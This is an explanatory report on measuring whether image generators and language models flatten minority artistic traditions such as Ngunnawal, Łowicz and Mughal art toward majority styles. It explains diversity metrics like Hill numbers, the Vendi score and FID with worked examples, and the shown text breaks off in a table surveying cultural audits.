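# Measuring whether generative models flatten minority artistic traditions toward majority styles

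## What it means to flatten an artistic tradition

Image generators and language models learn from large collections of pictures and text in which a few artistic styles are very common and most are rare. Artists, researchers and Indigenous organisations argue that these systems flatten the rarer traditions by producing them seldom, inaccurately, or in a form that resembles something better known. A tradition here means a body of art or writing with shared conventions of form, subject, material and use, such as Ulos weaving from Sumatra or the Sangam poetry of the ancient Tamils. A minority tradition is one that makes up a small share of a model's training data, though millions of people may practise it. A majority style makes up a large share, and a model tends to default to it when a request leaves the style open.

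*Calls to Protect Indigenous Intellectual Property from AI 'Cultural Theft'* (Vyver and Jash, 2025) describes a test by journalists at the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. In August 2025 they typed "Create an Aboriginal Dreamtime story artwork about Ngunnawal country" into a free ChatGPT account, and it produced a dot painting of two goannas (large monitor lizards). Jude Barlow, an elder of the Ngunnawal people of the Canberra region, told the journalists that none of her people's artwork is dot painting.

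One picture from one prompt is weak evidence, and the words "Aboriginal Dreamtime" already point toward the best-known Aboriginal style. ChatGPT's accompanying text described the design as a "safe zone" of generic dot-painting symbolism. OpenAI may have trained the system to avoid sacred designs, leaving only generic dots, but a model's account of its own reasons is poor evidence of what they were. Still, the case fits the general complaint, since a user named one people's art and got a recognisable, attractive picture in another people's style.

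### How the generators work

Most image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to a captioned image and have the model predict that noise from the noisy image and the caption. They adjust the model to reduce its error and repeat this over an enormous number of image-caption pairs. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. Training minimises the average error over all pairs, so a style with a thousand images among a billion has almost no effect on the trained model. If the captions of those thousand images say "Aboriginal art" and never name the particular people whose tradition it is, the model has little from which to learn how one people's art differs from another's.

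Many systems add a step called guidance. At each stage the model makes one prediction with the prompt, *p*, and one without it, *u*, and the system uses *u* + *w*(*p* − *u*). When *w* is greater than 1, the result overshoots *p* and exaggerates whatever sets this prompt apart from images in general. The pictures match the prompt more closely and vary less.

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. To write, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls the draw by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. A token three times as likely as another at *T* = 1 becomes nine times as likely at *T* = 0.5, so a low temperature favours common phrasing over rare phrasing. Some newer image generators build pictures in the same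 way, token by token.

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after this first large training run. They may fine-tune it on chosen examples or use preference tuning, in which raters compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the generator is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The raters' instructions therefore matter a good deal. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) instructed raters to weigh image quality and aesthetics above the match between image and text for most tasks, except when one image matched the text clearly better and looked only slightly worse. Under that rule, raters can prefer a polished picture in the wrong tradition to a rough one in the tradition requested.

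To compare thousands of outputs, researchers usually rely on an encoder, a model that turns an image or text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar items should get similar embeddings. CLIP, a widely used encoder, places images and captions in the same space, so a researcher can compute how close a picture is to the words "Mughal miniature". *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) points out that a low score can mean either that the generator missed the style or that CLIP failed to recognise it.

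### Four changes

Presence is the rate at which a tradition appears when the prompt doesn't ask for it. A researcher can measure it by prompting for "a painting" a thousand times and counting the images that show the tradition. It is harder to say what the rate should be, because a tradition's shares of living practitioners, museum collections and training data will all differ. Presence can also rise while accuracy falls. The Conversation's *'Australiana' Images Made by AI Are Racist and Full of Tired Clichés* (2025) reports that GPT-5 drew "an Australian's house" as a suburban brick home and "an Aboriginal Australian's house" as an outback hut under a dot-painted sky, although the prompt asked only for a house.

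Fidelity is how well an output follows the conventions of the tradition the user requested. In nine workshops with over 200 participants, Prasad, Singh and Simmons (*Beyond Bias*, 2026) repeatedly heard that prompts for Mughal miniatures returned a generic "Indian royal court", with symmetrical palaces and decorative clothing but little of the paintings' dense narrative and layered symbolism. These are participants' observations, and nobody counted how often this happened.

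Generators can reproduce an artwork's appearance more easily than its meaning. In *A Framework for Critical Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Foka (2024) gave three generators a detailed description of Jan van Eyck's *Arnolfini Portrait* and assessed the form and symbolism of the results, as an art historian would. Midjourney reproduced the composition, colour and light but often omitted the religious symbols. Someone who knew only what the painting looks like would have judged the results faithful. Because van Eyck belongs to the European canon, missing symbolism alone cannot show that a generator treats minority art worse.

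A set of pictures can be too narrow even when every picture in it is accurate. Internal variety is the range of outputs within one tradition, compared with the range of real works in it. One common measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct items a set effectively contains. Participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025) noticed that the model showed Western children in varied settings, including museums, but showed Sub-Saharan African children mostly at school, although no single school picture was wrong. Similarly, a generator that produced faultless Mughal miniatures, always of the same court scene, would lack internal variety. Variety is also separate from fidelity, since a generator could produce a hundred different pictures that are all wrong.

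Separability is how reliably a judge can tell the outputs for two traditions apart. Joyce, in *Wycinanki*, a manual of Polish papercutting, distinguishes the one-colour cut-outs of the Kurpie region from the layered, multicoloured ones of Łowicz. Suppose a model starts returning multicoloured roosters for both names, while its Łowicz work stays as good and as varied as before. The difference between the regions is lost. Kurpie fidelity has fallen too, but a checklist covering only paper, birds and symmetry would not detect that. A sorting test can detect the lost difference without a checklist, using a knowledgeable judge who sorts the outputs by tradition and also sorts real works for comparison. Arts Law's *The problem with AI generated images* describes a real loss of this sort in AI-generated stock images, where generic symbols replace Aboriginal body markings that are unique to each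 language group. A sorting test can still miss errors, because two traditions can remain perfectly distinguishable while the model gets both wrong.

### Direction and caricature

A fall in any of these measures does not show whether the outputs moved toward a majority style, so that claim needs a separate test. Researchers can compare the average embeddings of the real works, the generated works, and the suspected majority style. If the outputs drifted toward the majority style, their average must be closer to it than the average of the real works is. This alone is not enough, because outputs that merely lose detail may move closer to many styles at once, so a careful study also measures the distance to other styles that could have influenced the outputs.

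A study also has to choose the right majority style for comparison. The Ngunnawal picture moved toward desert dot painting, another Aboriginal style. Dot painting is presumably a tiny part of the training data compared with European oil painting, and is a majority style only among images labeled "Aboriginal". A study that looked only for drift toward Western illustration would have missed this change.

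Sometimes a model flattens a work by making it look more finished. In *The Art That Poses Back* (2026), the artist Ion Grigorescu was shown ChatGPT's version of his painting *Măriuca* and objected that the original was never meant to be visually complete. He thought only the bed cover kept its spirit and the rest was excessive. This is one artist's view of one picture, but it describes how the picture changed, which a low quality score would not. The prompt can also be responsible for the added polish. In another test, the ABC had ChatGPT write a prompt for Midjourney, and the prompt asked for "ultra-realistic, 8k resolution, museum-quality" dot painting, so Midjourney was following instructions if it produced a glossy picture.

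A generator can also misrepresent a tradition by exaggerating a few of its famous features. The resulting caricature is further from the majority style than the real works are, but it is inaccurate. A model would be doing this if it put the swirls of *The Starry Night* into every picture requested in Van Gogh's style, since many of his paintings have none. The overshoot in guidance could plausibly produce such caricatures because it amplifies what sets a prompt apart.

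Caricature complicates measurement because several natural scores reward it. In *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2021), two annotators rated images in 51 styles across 12 subjects on a scale from 1 (no motifs of the style) to 5 (a very high number of motifs). A picture crammed with motifs gets the top score on this scale, and it would also do well in a sorting test.

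### What to compare with

Measuring what a model has lost requires a baseline, and only real works can show a gap between its output and the tradition itself. But generators imitate every tradition imperfectly. In the survey behind *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles* (2025), people took about 28% of the generated images for human work, and the generators did best with the art of the last century and some nineteenth-century styles. The artists in *The Art That Poses Back* gave ChatGPT's pastiches of their own works 4.83 out of 10. A gap between real and generated Ngunnawal art therefore means little until someone measures the same gap for a majority style such as Dutch still life. If the gap is wider for the minority tradition, scarce data is a plausible cause.

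Comparing a model with an earlier one shows whether a tradition is faring better or worse from one release to the next. An earlier model is also the natural baseline for studying model collapse, the degradation of models trained on the output of their predecessors. The comparison rarely identifies the cause of a change, because developers change the data, the architecture and the tuning together. A model can also improve on a bad predecessor and still produce output far from the tradition's real works.

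Comparing a model with its own version from before post-training is the best way to isolate the effect of post-training. Both versions share a first training run, so if researchers prompt and sample them alike, post-training explains the difference. But this comparison can't detect earlier losses. If aesthetic filters removed most images of a tradition before training began, both versions will lack it and researchers will find no loss. Companies also seldom release the earlier version of their most popular systems, so outside researchers are more likely to study models with published weights.

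### Assimilation and the missing original

Ania Malinowska makes the broadest claim about the direction of flattening. Malinowska's paper in *Homogenised Heritage*, an issue of the journal Disegno on AI and Central Europe, describes "AI assimilationism", in which global AI systems make local aesthetics visible only after standardising them to suit Western, and particularly American, norms. Malinowska argues that local terms and distinctions are lost because English is the default language of prompts and datasets. Systems also favour what is already popular, which makes it more popular still, and vague labels such as "Slavic decorative" replace the names of regions. Minority forms then circulate widely, but in a narrow and marketable version, while Western work is still treated as universal. On this view, a tradition's greater presence is not reassuring, because it comes from representing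 the tradition less faithfully.

The evidence is weaker than the argument. Malinowska reports that Midjourney and DALL-E, given Polish folk art such as Łowicz cut-outs, replace bold primary colours with pastels and add glossy finishes and too much symmetry. The paper prints one ChatGPT version of a Łowicz pattern beside an "original" that is an unattributed image from the web. But real Łowicz cut-outs can also be symmetrical and glossy. A description of one on Google Arts & Culture lists symmetry among the characteristic features and traces the craft to the invention of coloured glossy paper in the nineteenth century. The Museum of International Folk Art's *Wycinanki*, which Jadwiga Lukowska made in Łowicz around 1960, also uses glossy coloured paper. The outputs may still be more symmetrical than real cut-outs, or shiny in a different way, but one pair of pictures can't establish that.

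A larger set of real works would help, but someone would have to choose which works to include. The State Ethnographic Museum in Warsaw's *Łowicz region traditional folk costume* records that the striped fabrics had a red background until about 1914 and an orange one through the 1920s, before aniline dyes brought in greens, blues, violets and greys in the 1930s. A generator that produced cool-colored stripes would therefore be accurate for 1935 but not for 1900.

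Dot painting in its present form has a short and contested history. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Papunya Tula*, Aboriginal men at Papunya, a government settlement west of Alice Springs, began painting traditional designs in acrylics on small boards in 1971. Some in the community objected that the boards exposed secret knowledge, and the painters changed their styles to hide it. Kluge-Ruhe Aboriginal Art Collection's *Why all the dots?* explains that dots have long been used in ceremony, but that the early boards had few of them and dots spread after 1972. Some scholars think the painters used dots to cover sacred elements. The anthropologist Fred Myers puts more weight on the painters' wish for a pulsing optical effect that expresses ancestral power. Audiences came to expect dots, and artists began using them as shorthand for their identity.

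This history partly supports Malinowska, since visibility brought some standardisation decades before image generators existed. But the painters chose it, partly to protect what they did not want to show, and a judge who held them to the conventions of 1970 would have marked their work as inauthentic. Vaughan and Woolagoodja (2026), in *How AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge*, reject the assumption that ancient Aboriginal cultures must be static. Participants in Prasad and colleagues' workshops made Mughal miniatures of women riding bicycles, which any fidelity measure that requires historical subjects would count as failures.

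Some mistakes are plain even without a fixed original. Barlow's objection needs no theory of authenticity. Similarly, Dirga (2025), in *AI-generated Aboriginal art fakes 'disrespectful and upsetting'*, asked experts about a supposed rock painting of Wandjina, a creation spirit, and learned that it did not match traditional work in the region. Finer judgements are harder because the standard has to come from particular people. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, accept that cultural representation has no definitive ground truth. They separate deciding what to measure from building and applying the instrument, and they involve community members in that decision. Residents of Kerala discussed how a generator should and should not show the white and gold Kasavu saree, and residents of Tamil Nadu did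 the same for the mridangam, a drum. The researchers treat these participants as experts in their own experience, not as representatives of a whole population, so another group might write a different rubric. A fidelity score therefore measures agreement with the people who wrote the rubric.

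## How diversity is counted

A rubric can score a single picture, but presence, internal variety and drift toward a majority style can only be measured across a whole set of outputs, which means reducing hundreds of pictures or poems to a few numbers. Most of the formulas come from machine learning or from ecology, where biologists have long argued about how to count species. The formulas often give conflicting results, and scores on several can improve while a tradition disappears from the outputs.

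### Averages and repeated words

The simplest method compares every output with every other. Let *k*(*x*, *y*) be the similarity of two outputs, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For *n* outputs,

mean pairwise similarity = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

and one minus this is the mean dissimilarity. The similarities usually come from an encoder, as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings.

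Mean dissimilarity becomes less sensitive as variety grows. For a set split equally among *m* wholly different styles, it is 1 − 1/*m*, so going from 40 styles to 20 lowers it by less than 3%, from 0.975 to 0.95. It can also stay high when a set contains many duplicates. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) compares programs that generate molecules. One program ranked among the most diverse by mean dissimilarity but last by the paper's own measure. It produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules, far enough apart to keep the average high. An image generator that repeats a few stock compositions for each tradition could score high for the same reason.

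Researchers often measure the diversity of text by counting repeated wording. An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and the distinct *n*-gram score is the number of different *n*-grams divided by the total number. The phrase "a red bird and a red tree" contains six two-word sequences, but only five are different because "a red" occurs twice, so its score is 5/6. Long texts reuse common phrases and score lower, so the outputs being compared should be similar in length.

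Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a machine translation score that measures what proportion of a text's short word sequences, usually one to four words long, also occur in a set of reference texts. BLEU combines the proportions for each length as a geometric mean and penalises texts that are too short. To calculate self-BLEU, researchers score each output using the other outputs as references, then average the scores. A high value means the outputs resemble one another, so many papers report 1 − self-BLEU, which is higher when outputs are more diverse.

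The compression ratio does not require choosing *n*. The researcher joins all the outputs into one file, compresses it with a program such as gzip, and divides the original size by the compressed size. The program stores a repeated string as a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text gives a higher ratio.

All three text measures measure variation in wording, which can change while the ideas stay the same. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the language model Gemma 3 answered creative problem-solving questions 15 times each. When the model revised its answers using its own feedback, 1 − self-BLEU rose from 47.7 to 52.1 on a scale of 100. A measure based on embeddings, which should reflect meaning, stayed at 1.67 out of a possible 15. Likewise, a model asked for Sangam poems could use different words in each poem and still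 write four rhymed stanzas every time.

### Distance from real works

Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares generated images with a reference set of real ones. An encoder turns both sets into embeddings, and the researcher computes the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ (which records how the embeddings spread out) for each. With *r* for real and *g* for generated,

FID = |μr − μg|² + trace(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

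A lower FID means the generated works match the real ones more closely. If each embedding were a single number, the formula would reduce to (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)², where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, and r and g mark the real and generated works. Suppose the real works have a standard deviation of 1. A generator that always produces the exact average work gets an FID of 1. So does a generator that has the full variety of the real works but whose outputs are all shifted by 1. The same score can therefore reflect either lost variety or lost fidelity.

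FID also treats the proportions in the reference set as correct. If one in 10,000 reference images comes from a particular tradition, a generator with a perfect FID should produce images from that tradition about as rarely. Li, Aksan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting*, which tests a way to make rare outputs more common. They report CMMD, a newer distance that uses CLIP embeddings, only as a partial guide to quality, because it penalises a generator for departing from the reference distribution even when the departure is intended.

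Precision and recall measure two kinds of failure separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside the region occupied by real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall inside the region occupied by generated ones. In a common version, each region is the union of balls around that set's image embeddings, with each ball just large enough to reach the embedding's *k*-th nearest neighbour in the same set.

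Recall is closer to what a study of flattening needs, because it falls when the generator stops producing anything similar to some of the real works. But if a tradition makes up 1% of the reference set, its complete loss can lower recall by at most 0.01. A researcher can avoid this by computing recall over that tradition's works alone. Recall also ignores how often the generator produces each kind of work. Among three generators of cat pictures that Friedman and Dieng compared, the one with the highest recall (0.52) had the lowest Vendi score, 13.1 against 15.1 for the real photographs. They suggest it may have been producing many near-duplicates.

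### Effective numbers

Ecologists have a more intuitive unit, the effective number of species. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, points out that there are eight species of great ape but that 99.99% of all great apes are human, so in one sense there is effectively a single species. Hill numbers express this idea. If the shares of *m* styles are *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, the Hill number of order *q* is

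D(q) = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₘ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The Hill number of order 0 is the number of styles present, however rare. At order 2 it is 1/Σ*p*ᵢ², where *p*ᵢ is the share of outputs in style *i*. This is the reciprocal of the chance that two randomly chosen outputs share a style. As the order *q* goes to infinity, the Hill number approaches one divided by the largest share. Its formula is undefined at *q* = 1, but as *q* approaches 1 its values approach exp(*H*), where *H* = −Σ*p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next output's style is. For *m* equally common styles, every order gives *m*.

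Jost argues in *Entropy and diversity* that researchers should convert raw entropies to effective numbers, because entropies are not diversities. When 40 equally common styles shrink to 20, the Shannon entropy falls only from 3.69 to 3.00, but the effective number of styles (the Hill number) falls from 40 to 20.

The order *q* determines how much a rare style counts. Suppose two styles have 49.5% of the outputs each and a third has 1%. If the third vanishes and the other two take half each, the order-0 diversity falls from 3 to 2, the order-1 diversity from 2.10 to 2, and the order-2 diversity from 2.04 to 2. *The maximum entropy of a metric space* (2019) notes that when a community loses rare species and the remaining ones even out, its diversity falls at low orders and rises at high ones. An audit that reported only a high order could therefore record the loss of a tradition as a gain in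 diversity.

Hill numbers treat every two styles as equally different. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, object that on this basis six species of barnacle are as diverse as six dramatically different species. Their own number adds a table *Z* of similarities, in which *Z*ᵢⱼ runs from 0 to 1. First they compute how ordinary each species is, meaning its average similarity to a randomly chosen individual:

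(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

The diversity is then

D(q) = (Σᵢ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q))

If different species have no similarity, (*Zp*)ᵢ equals *p*ᵢ and the formula gives the Hill number. Any similarity between them raises (*Zp*)ᵢ, so the Leinster–Cobbold number never exceeds the Hill number of the same order. At order 2, the Leinster–Cobbold number is one divided by the mean pairwise similarity, which turns the average from the start of this section into an effective number. Two equally common styles with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.33 styles.

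### Thirty pictures of Vienna

In *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026) applied both formulas to OpenAI's image generators. They gave each one the prompt "Generate an image of Vienna" in 30 separate sessions and identified the main landmark in each picture. GPT Image 1 drew St. Stephen's Cathedral 29 times.

Liu and colleagues calculated the similarities from Wikidata, an open database in which each landmark belongs to a type, and each type to broader types. If the shortest path between two landmarks has *d* steps, their similarity is 1/(1 + *d*). St. Stephen's is three steps from Karlskirche, another church, and four from the State Opera, so the similarities are 0.25 and 0.20. The highest Hill number for any system was 6, while every Leinster–Cobbold number was below 3.5. They conclude that the systems are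 considerably less diverse than the Hill numbers indicate.

Part of that gap comes from the similarity scale. Every pair of landmarks in the study has a similarity of at least 0.20, even if they have little in common. Six equally common landmarks, with a similarity of 0.20 between each pair, would have a Hill number of 6 but a Leinster–Cobbold number of only 3. The drop shows that the formula takes similarity into account, but the size of the drop depends on a convention about counting steps in a database.

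The two measures also put different generators first. DALL·E 2, the oldest, had the highest Hill numbers at orders above about 1, and GPT Image 1.5, the newest, had the highest Leinster–Cobbold numbers at orders above about 1.5. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that diversity measures should account for similarity. However, their appendix's lists of the landmark in every picture suggest another explanation. Ten of DALL·E 2's pictures had no identifiable main landmark from Vienna. Some were mosaics, some contained garbled lettering, and one showed Milan Cathedral. DALL·E 2's order-2 Hill number is 2.90 if those ten count together as one extra landmark, but 1.90 if they are left out, which is below GPT Image 1.5's 2.41.

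Without the failed pictures, GPT Image 1.5 also leads DALL·E 2 on the order-2 Leinster–Cobbold number, by about 1.84 to 1.61. Accounting for similarity lowers both scores but does not change which generator is ahead. DALL·E 2 had led because its failures counted as variety, and the same could easily happen in a study of art. If a generator often produces the wrong thing for "Kurpie cut-out", its mistakes may look more varied than another generator's correct pictures, so researchers need to decide how to handle failures before they compute any diversity score.

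### The Vendi score

Hill and Leinster–Cobbold numbers are simplest to use when someone can sort the outputs into kinds. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, works directly on the individual outputs. The researcher puts all the pairwise similarities into an *n*-by-*n* table *K*, divides every entry by *n*, and computes the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result. Each eigenvalue is roughly the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of variation. The eigenvalues are never negative and they add up to 1, so they can take the place of the shares in the order-1 Hill number:

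Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score is 1 if all *n* outputs are identical and *n* if no two have anything in common. Two pictures with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, and a score of 1.75. The Leinster–Cobbold number for the same two pictures is 1.33, so results from the two formulas can't be compared.

The Vendi score also reflects how features combine, which Friedman and Dieng demonstrate with coloured shapes. Suppose instead that two sets of paper cut-outs each contain equal numbers of roosters and trees. In the first set, half of each subject is in a single colour and half is layered, so there are four equally common kinds. In the second, every rooster is layered and every tree has a single colour. Two cut-outs have a similarity of 1 if they match in both subject and technique, 0.5 if they match in one, and 0 if they match in neither. Both sets have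 a mean similarity of 0.5 and a Leinster–Cobbold number of 2, but the Vendi score is 2.83 for the first and 2.0 for the second. If a generator began to draw each subject in only one technique, its Vendi score would therefore fall while its mean similarity stayed the same.

The Vendi score can be calculated for other orders by putting the eigenvalues into the general Hill formula. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity because they are more sensitive to rare items. It recommends infinite order for detecting duplicates.

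No version of the Vendi score measures quality. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can score high, and they advise pairing the score with a measure of quality. The CUBE benchmark, described in the next section, does this by weighting one with the other. The warning also applies to the sampling methods, described later, that push a generator toward a higher Vendi score.

### When the score rises and a tradition disappears

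Suppose a generator's outputs fall into three styles with shares of 45%, 45% and 10%. Outputs in the same style are identical, and outputs in different styles have nothing in common. The eigenvalues that aren't zero are then simply the three shares:

Vendi score = exp(−0.45 ln 0.45 − 0.45 ln 0.45 − 0.10 ln 0.10) = exp(0.949) ≈ 2.58

If the next version of the generator never produces the 10% style and the two majority styles each make up half the outputs, the score falls to 2.0, as it should. But if the majority has instead split into three equal substyles with nothing in common, the score is exp(ln 3) = 3.0, so the generator appears 16% more diverse even though the minority style is gone.

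Changing the order does not solve the problem. At order 0 the number stays at 3, and at order 2 it rises from 2.41 to 3. The problem also remains when the new substyles partly resemble one another. With a similarity of 0.4 between each pair, the Vendi score is still 2.59, slightly above its starting value.

Pooled scores can hide a loss inside a tradition as well. Friedman and Dieng prove that when groups of outputs have nothing in common with each other, the pooled score is

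exp(H) × V₁^p₁ × V₂^p₂ × … × Vₘ^pₘ

where *H* is the entropy of the groups' shares and *V*ᵢ is the Vendi score within group *i*. Each group's internal variety counts only in proportion to its share. Suppose a majority style has 90% of the outputs and an internal score of 20, while a minority tradition has 10% and an internal score of 8. If the generator starts drawing the same picture every time for the minority tradition, its internal score drops from 8 to 1. A rise from 20 to about 25 in the majority style is enough to keep the pooled score where it was.

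The remedy is to report results by tradition, even if a pooled figure is also given. Ecologists make a similar separation. *How to partition diversity* (2014) distinguishes the diversity of each subcommunity in isolation, called alpha, from the diversity of the whole, called gamma. For art, a useful report would give each tradition's share of the outputs when the prompt leaves the style open. It would also compare the variety within each tradition's outputs, when the prompt names that tradition, with the variety in an equally large set of real works from it.

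### How far the outputs have moved

None of these scores gives a direction, but a researcher can turn the earlier comparison of average embeddings into a number. One way, offered here as an illustration and not as an established index, is to draw a line from the average embedding of the tradition's real works, *a*, to the average embedding of the suspected majority style, *b*. The researcher then finds the point on that line closest to the average of the generated works, *g*:

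drift = (g − a)·(b − a) / |b − a|²

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. A drift of 0 means the outputs have not moved toward the majority style, and 1 means they have moved as far as the majority's average in that direction.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the idea. If the tradition is at (0, 0), the majority style at (10, 0) and the generated average at (4, 3), the drift is (4 × 10 + 3 × 0)/100 = 0.4, so the outputs have moved 40% of the way to the majority style. The remaining 3 units are at right angles to the line between the tradition and the majority style, and represent some other kind of error, such as garbled detail or a pull toward a third style. The distance between the generated works and the real ones, which is 5, combines the drift with this other error.

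A negative drift would mean that the outputs have moved away from the majority style, as one would expect from a caricature. The average drift can mislead, because it is 0.5 both when half the outputs are faithful and half are in the majority style, and when every output is an even blend of the two. Plotting the drift of each output would distinguish these cases. The real and generated works should also show similar subjects, or the drift may reflect a difference in subject, such as religious scenes versus landscapes, instead of style. To estimate how much drift comes from sampling error alone, a researcher could split the real works at random into two halves and compute the drift of one half from the other.

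### The encoder decides what counts as different

Every measure based on embeddings depends on which works the encoder places close together. Friedman and Dieng computed Vendi scores for photographs from raw pixels and from the embeddings of Inception, an encoder trained to recognise objects. In a set of cat pictures, the main directions of variation corresponded to particular breeds when they used Inception, and to broad differences in brightness and colour when they used pixels. For Mughal miniatures, the Inception score might reflect how many kinds of animal appear and the pixel score how many palettes, but neither would necessarily reflect differences between schools of painting.

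An encoder trained on little art from a tradition may place all of that tradition's works close together. The real works will then appear to vary little, and a repetitive generator will seem to match their diversity. A later section covers how well encoders handle unfamiliar art.

The score also depends on the formula that turns distance into similarity. Many studies use a Gaussian kernel, *k* = exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the distance between two embeddings and σ is a bandwidth that the researcher chooses. If σ is very small, every output counts as unique, and if it is very large, they all count as the same. In Friedman and Dieng's study, small versions of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, had a Vendi score of 43.9 with Inception and cosine similarity. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) reports 2,534 for ImageNet with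 a newer encoder, DINOv2, and a Gaussian kernel. The image sizes and samples also differ, and neither score is a reliable count of the kinds of photograph in the collection.

Comparisons made within one setup are sturdier. Farnia and colleagues compared real photographs with the output of many generators, using four encoders, and the real photographs were at least as diverse every time. Even so, different measures can give very different impressions of the size of a loss. The researchers trained one generator, StyleGAN-XL, on all of ImageNet, on half of it and on a tenth of it, with these results:

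| Training images | Coverage | Recall | Order-2 Vendi | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.96 | 0.74 | 31.3 | 2,203 |
| Half | 0.94 | 0.59 | 20.8 | 1,432 |
| One tenth | 0.93 | 0.42 | 15.0 | 255 |

Coverage, the share of real images with at least one generated image nearby, hardly changed, while the Vendi score fell by almost 90%. A study that reported only coverage would have found almost no loss of diversity.

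### How many outputs to collect

Small samples make a generator look less diverse than it is. A generator that produces two wholly different styles equally often has a true Vendi score of 2. A sample of two outputs scores 1 half the time, when both show the same style, and 2 otherwise. The average log score is half of ln 2, which corresponds to a score of 1.41. With three outputs, the same calculation gives 1.61.

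Farnia and colleagues prove that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score never falls as the sample grows. They consider drawing *n* + 1 outputs and leaving out one at random. Averaged over all the ways of doing this, the normalised similarity structure of the smaller sets equals that of the full set. Entropy is concave, meaning the entropy of an average is at least as large as the average of the entropies, so the full set scores at least as high as the smaller sets do on average. Because the result concerns averages, a particular large sample can still score below a particular small one.

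The effect can persist in very large samples. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, found that the score for ImageNet had almost settled by 5,000 images when they used cosine similarity, but was still rising at 20,000 with a Gaussian kernel. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of images, so much larger samples are impractical.

A comparison between 1,000 outputs from one model and 5,000 from another is biased toward finding the second more diverse, because larger samples tend to contain more variety. Researchers should use equal numbers, draw several random subsets, and report the average and its uncertainty. Likewise, if only 60 real works from a tradition are available, they should be compared with random sets of 60 generated works.

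Equal sample sizes still don't make the comparison exact, because the shortfall is larger for more diverse sources. For *r* equally common and wholly different types and *n* samples, the shortfall in entropy is about (*r* − 1)/(2*n*), according to a classical approximation that Farnia and colleagues cite. With 500 samples, a tradition with 100 types would score about 91 and a generator with 10 types about 9.9, so the measured ratio would be about nine to one instead of the true ten to one. When a generator is less diverse than the tradition it imitates, a comparison with equal sample sizes will therefore tend to understate the loss.

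The order-2 score is much easier to estimate. Ospanov and Farnia prove that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for any kernel. They also propose a version of the ordinary Vendi score that keeps only the largest eigenvalues and spreads the remainder evenly among them, which also converges with fewer samples. But both methods gain stability by giving less weight to small eigenvalues, and a rare tradition's contribution to a pooled set is likely to be in the small ones. The low orders that respond most to rare styles also need the most data. Measuring each tradition separately helps because the tradition is no longer rare within its own sample, but it cannot make up for a shortage of real works to compare with.

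## Audits of generated images

*Biases in Generative Art* (Srinivasan and Uchino, 2021), the first art-historical audit of image generators, surveyed papers, websites and apps that imitated established styles, and examined ten cases. Ukiyo-e, the Japanese tradition of woodblock prints and paintings, was the only non-Western form among them, because Srinivasan and Uchino found few tools that attempted any other.

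Srinivasan and Uchino examined individual pictures closely. In one, CycleGAN, a 2017 model, had repainted a photograph of a field of red flowers in the style of Van Gogh, but the red disappeared and the field looked parched. They compared the result with *Green Ears of Wheat* (1888), where Van Gogh painted red flowers in a similar field, and with letters in which he praised the contrast of red and green. Their criticism of the picture is convincing, but it doesn't show how often the model failed.

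Text-to-image generators ended the shortage of tools because users can name any tradition in a prompt. Researchers have since run much larger audits, often with raters from the countries concerned. But most of their prompts are for images of food, buildings, clothing and everyday objects, and much less is known about art.

### Five audits and their share of art

*Beyond Aesthetics* (Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) introduced CUBE, a set of about 1,000 prompts that each name one popular dish, landmark or kind of art from one of eight countries. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) covers 300 artefacts from 64 countries. The CULTDIFF benchmark, from *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues, 2025), covers 50 buildings, 50 garments and 50 foods from each of ten countries. The largest set of pictures comes from *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues,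 2026), with 160,000 generated images of ten ordinary things, such as houses, cars and cooking pots, in 16 countries. *Exposing Blindspots* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested both image generators and image editors on six countries.

| Audit | Generators (year of release) | Countries | Art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kannen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion XL, Imagen 2 (2023); Playground and Realistic Vision (versions available by mid-2024) | 8 | 193 prompts of about 1,000 |
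| Rege and colleagues, human ratings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022); Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1 [dev] (2024) | 64 | 50 artefacts of 300 |
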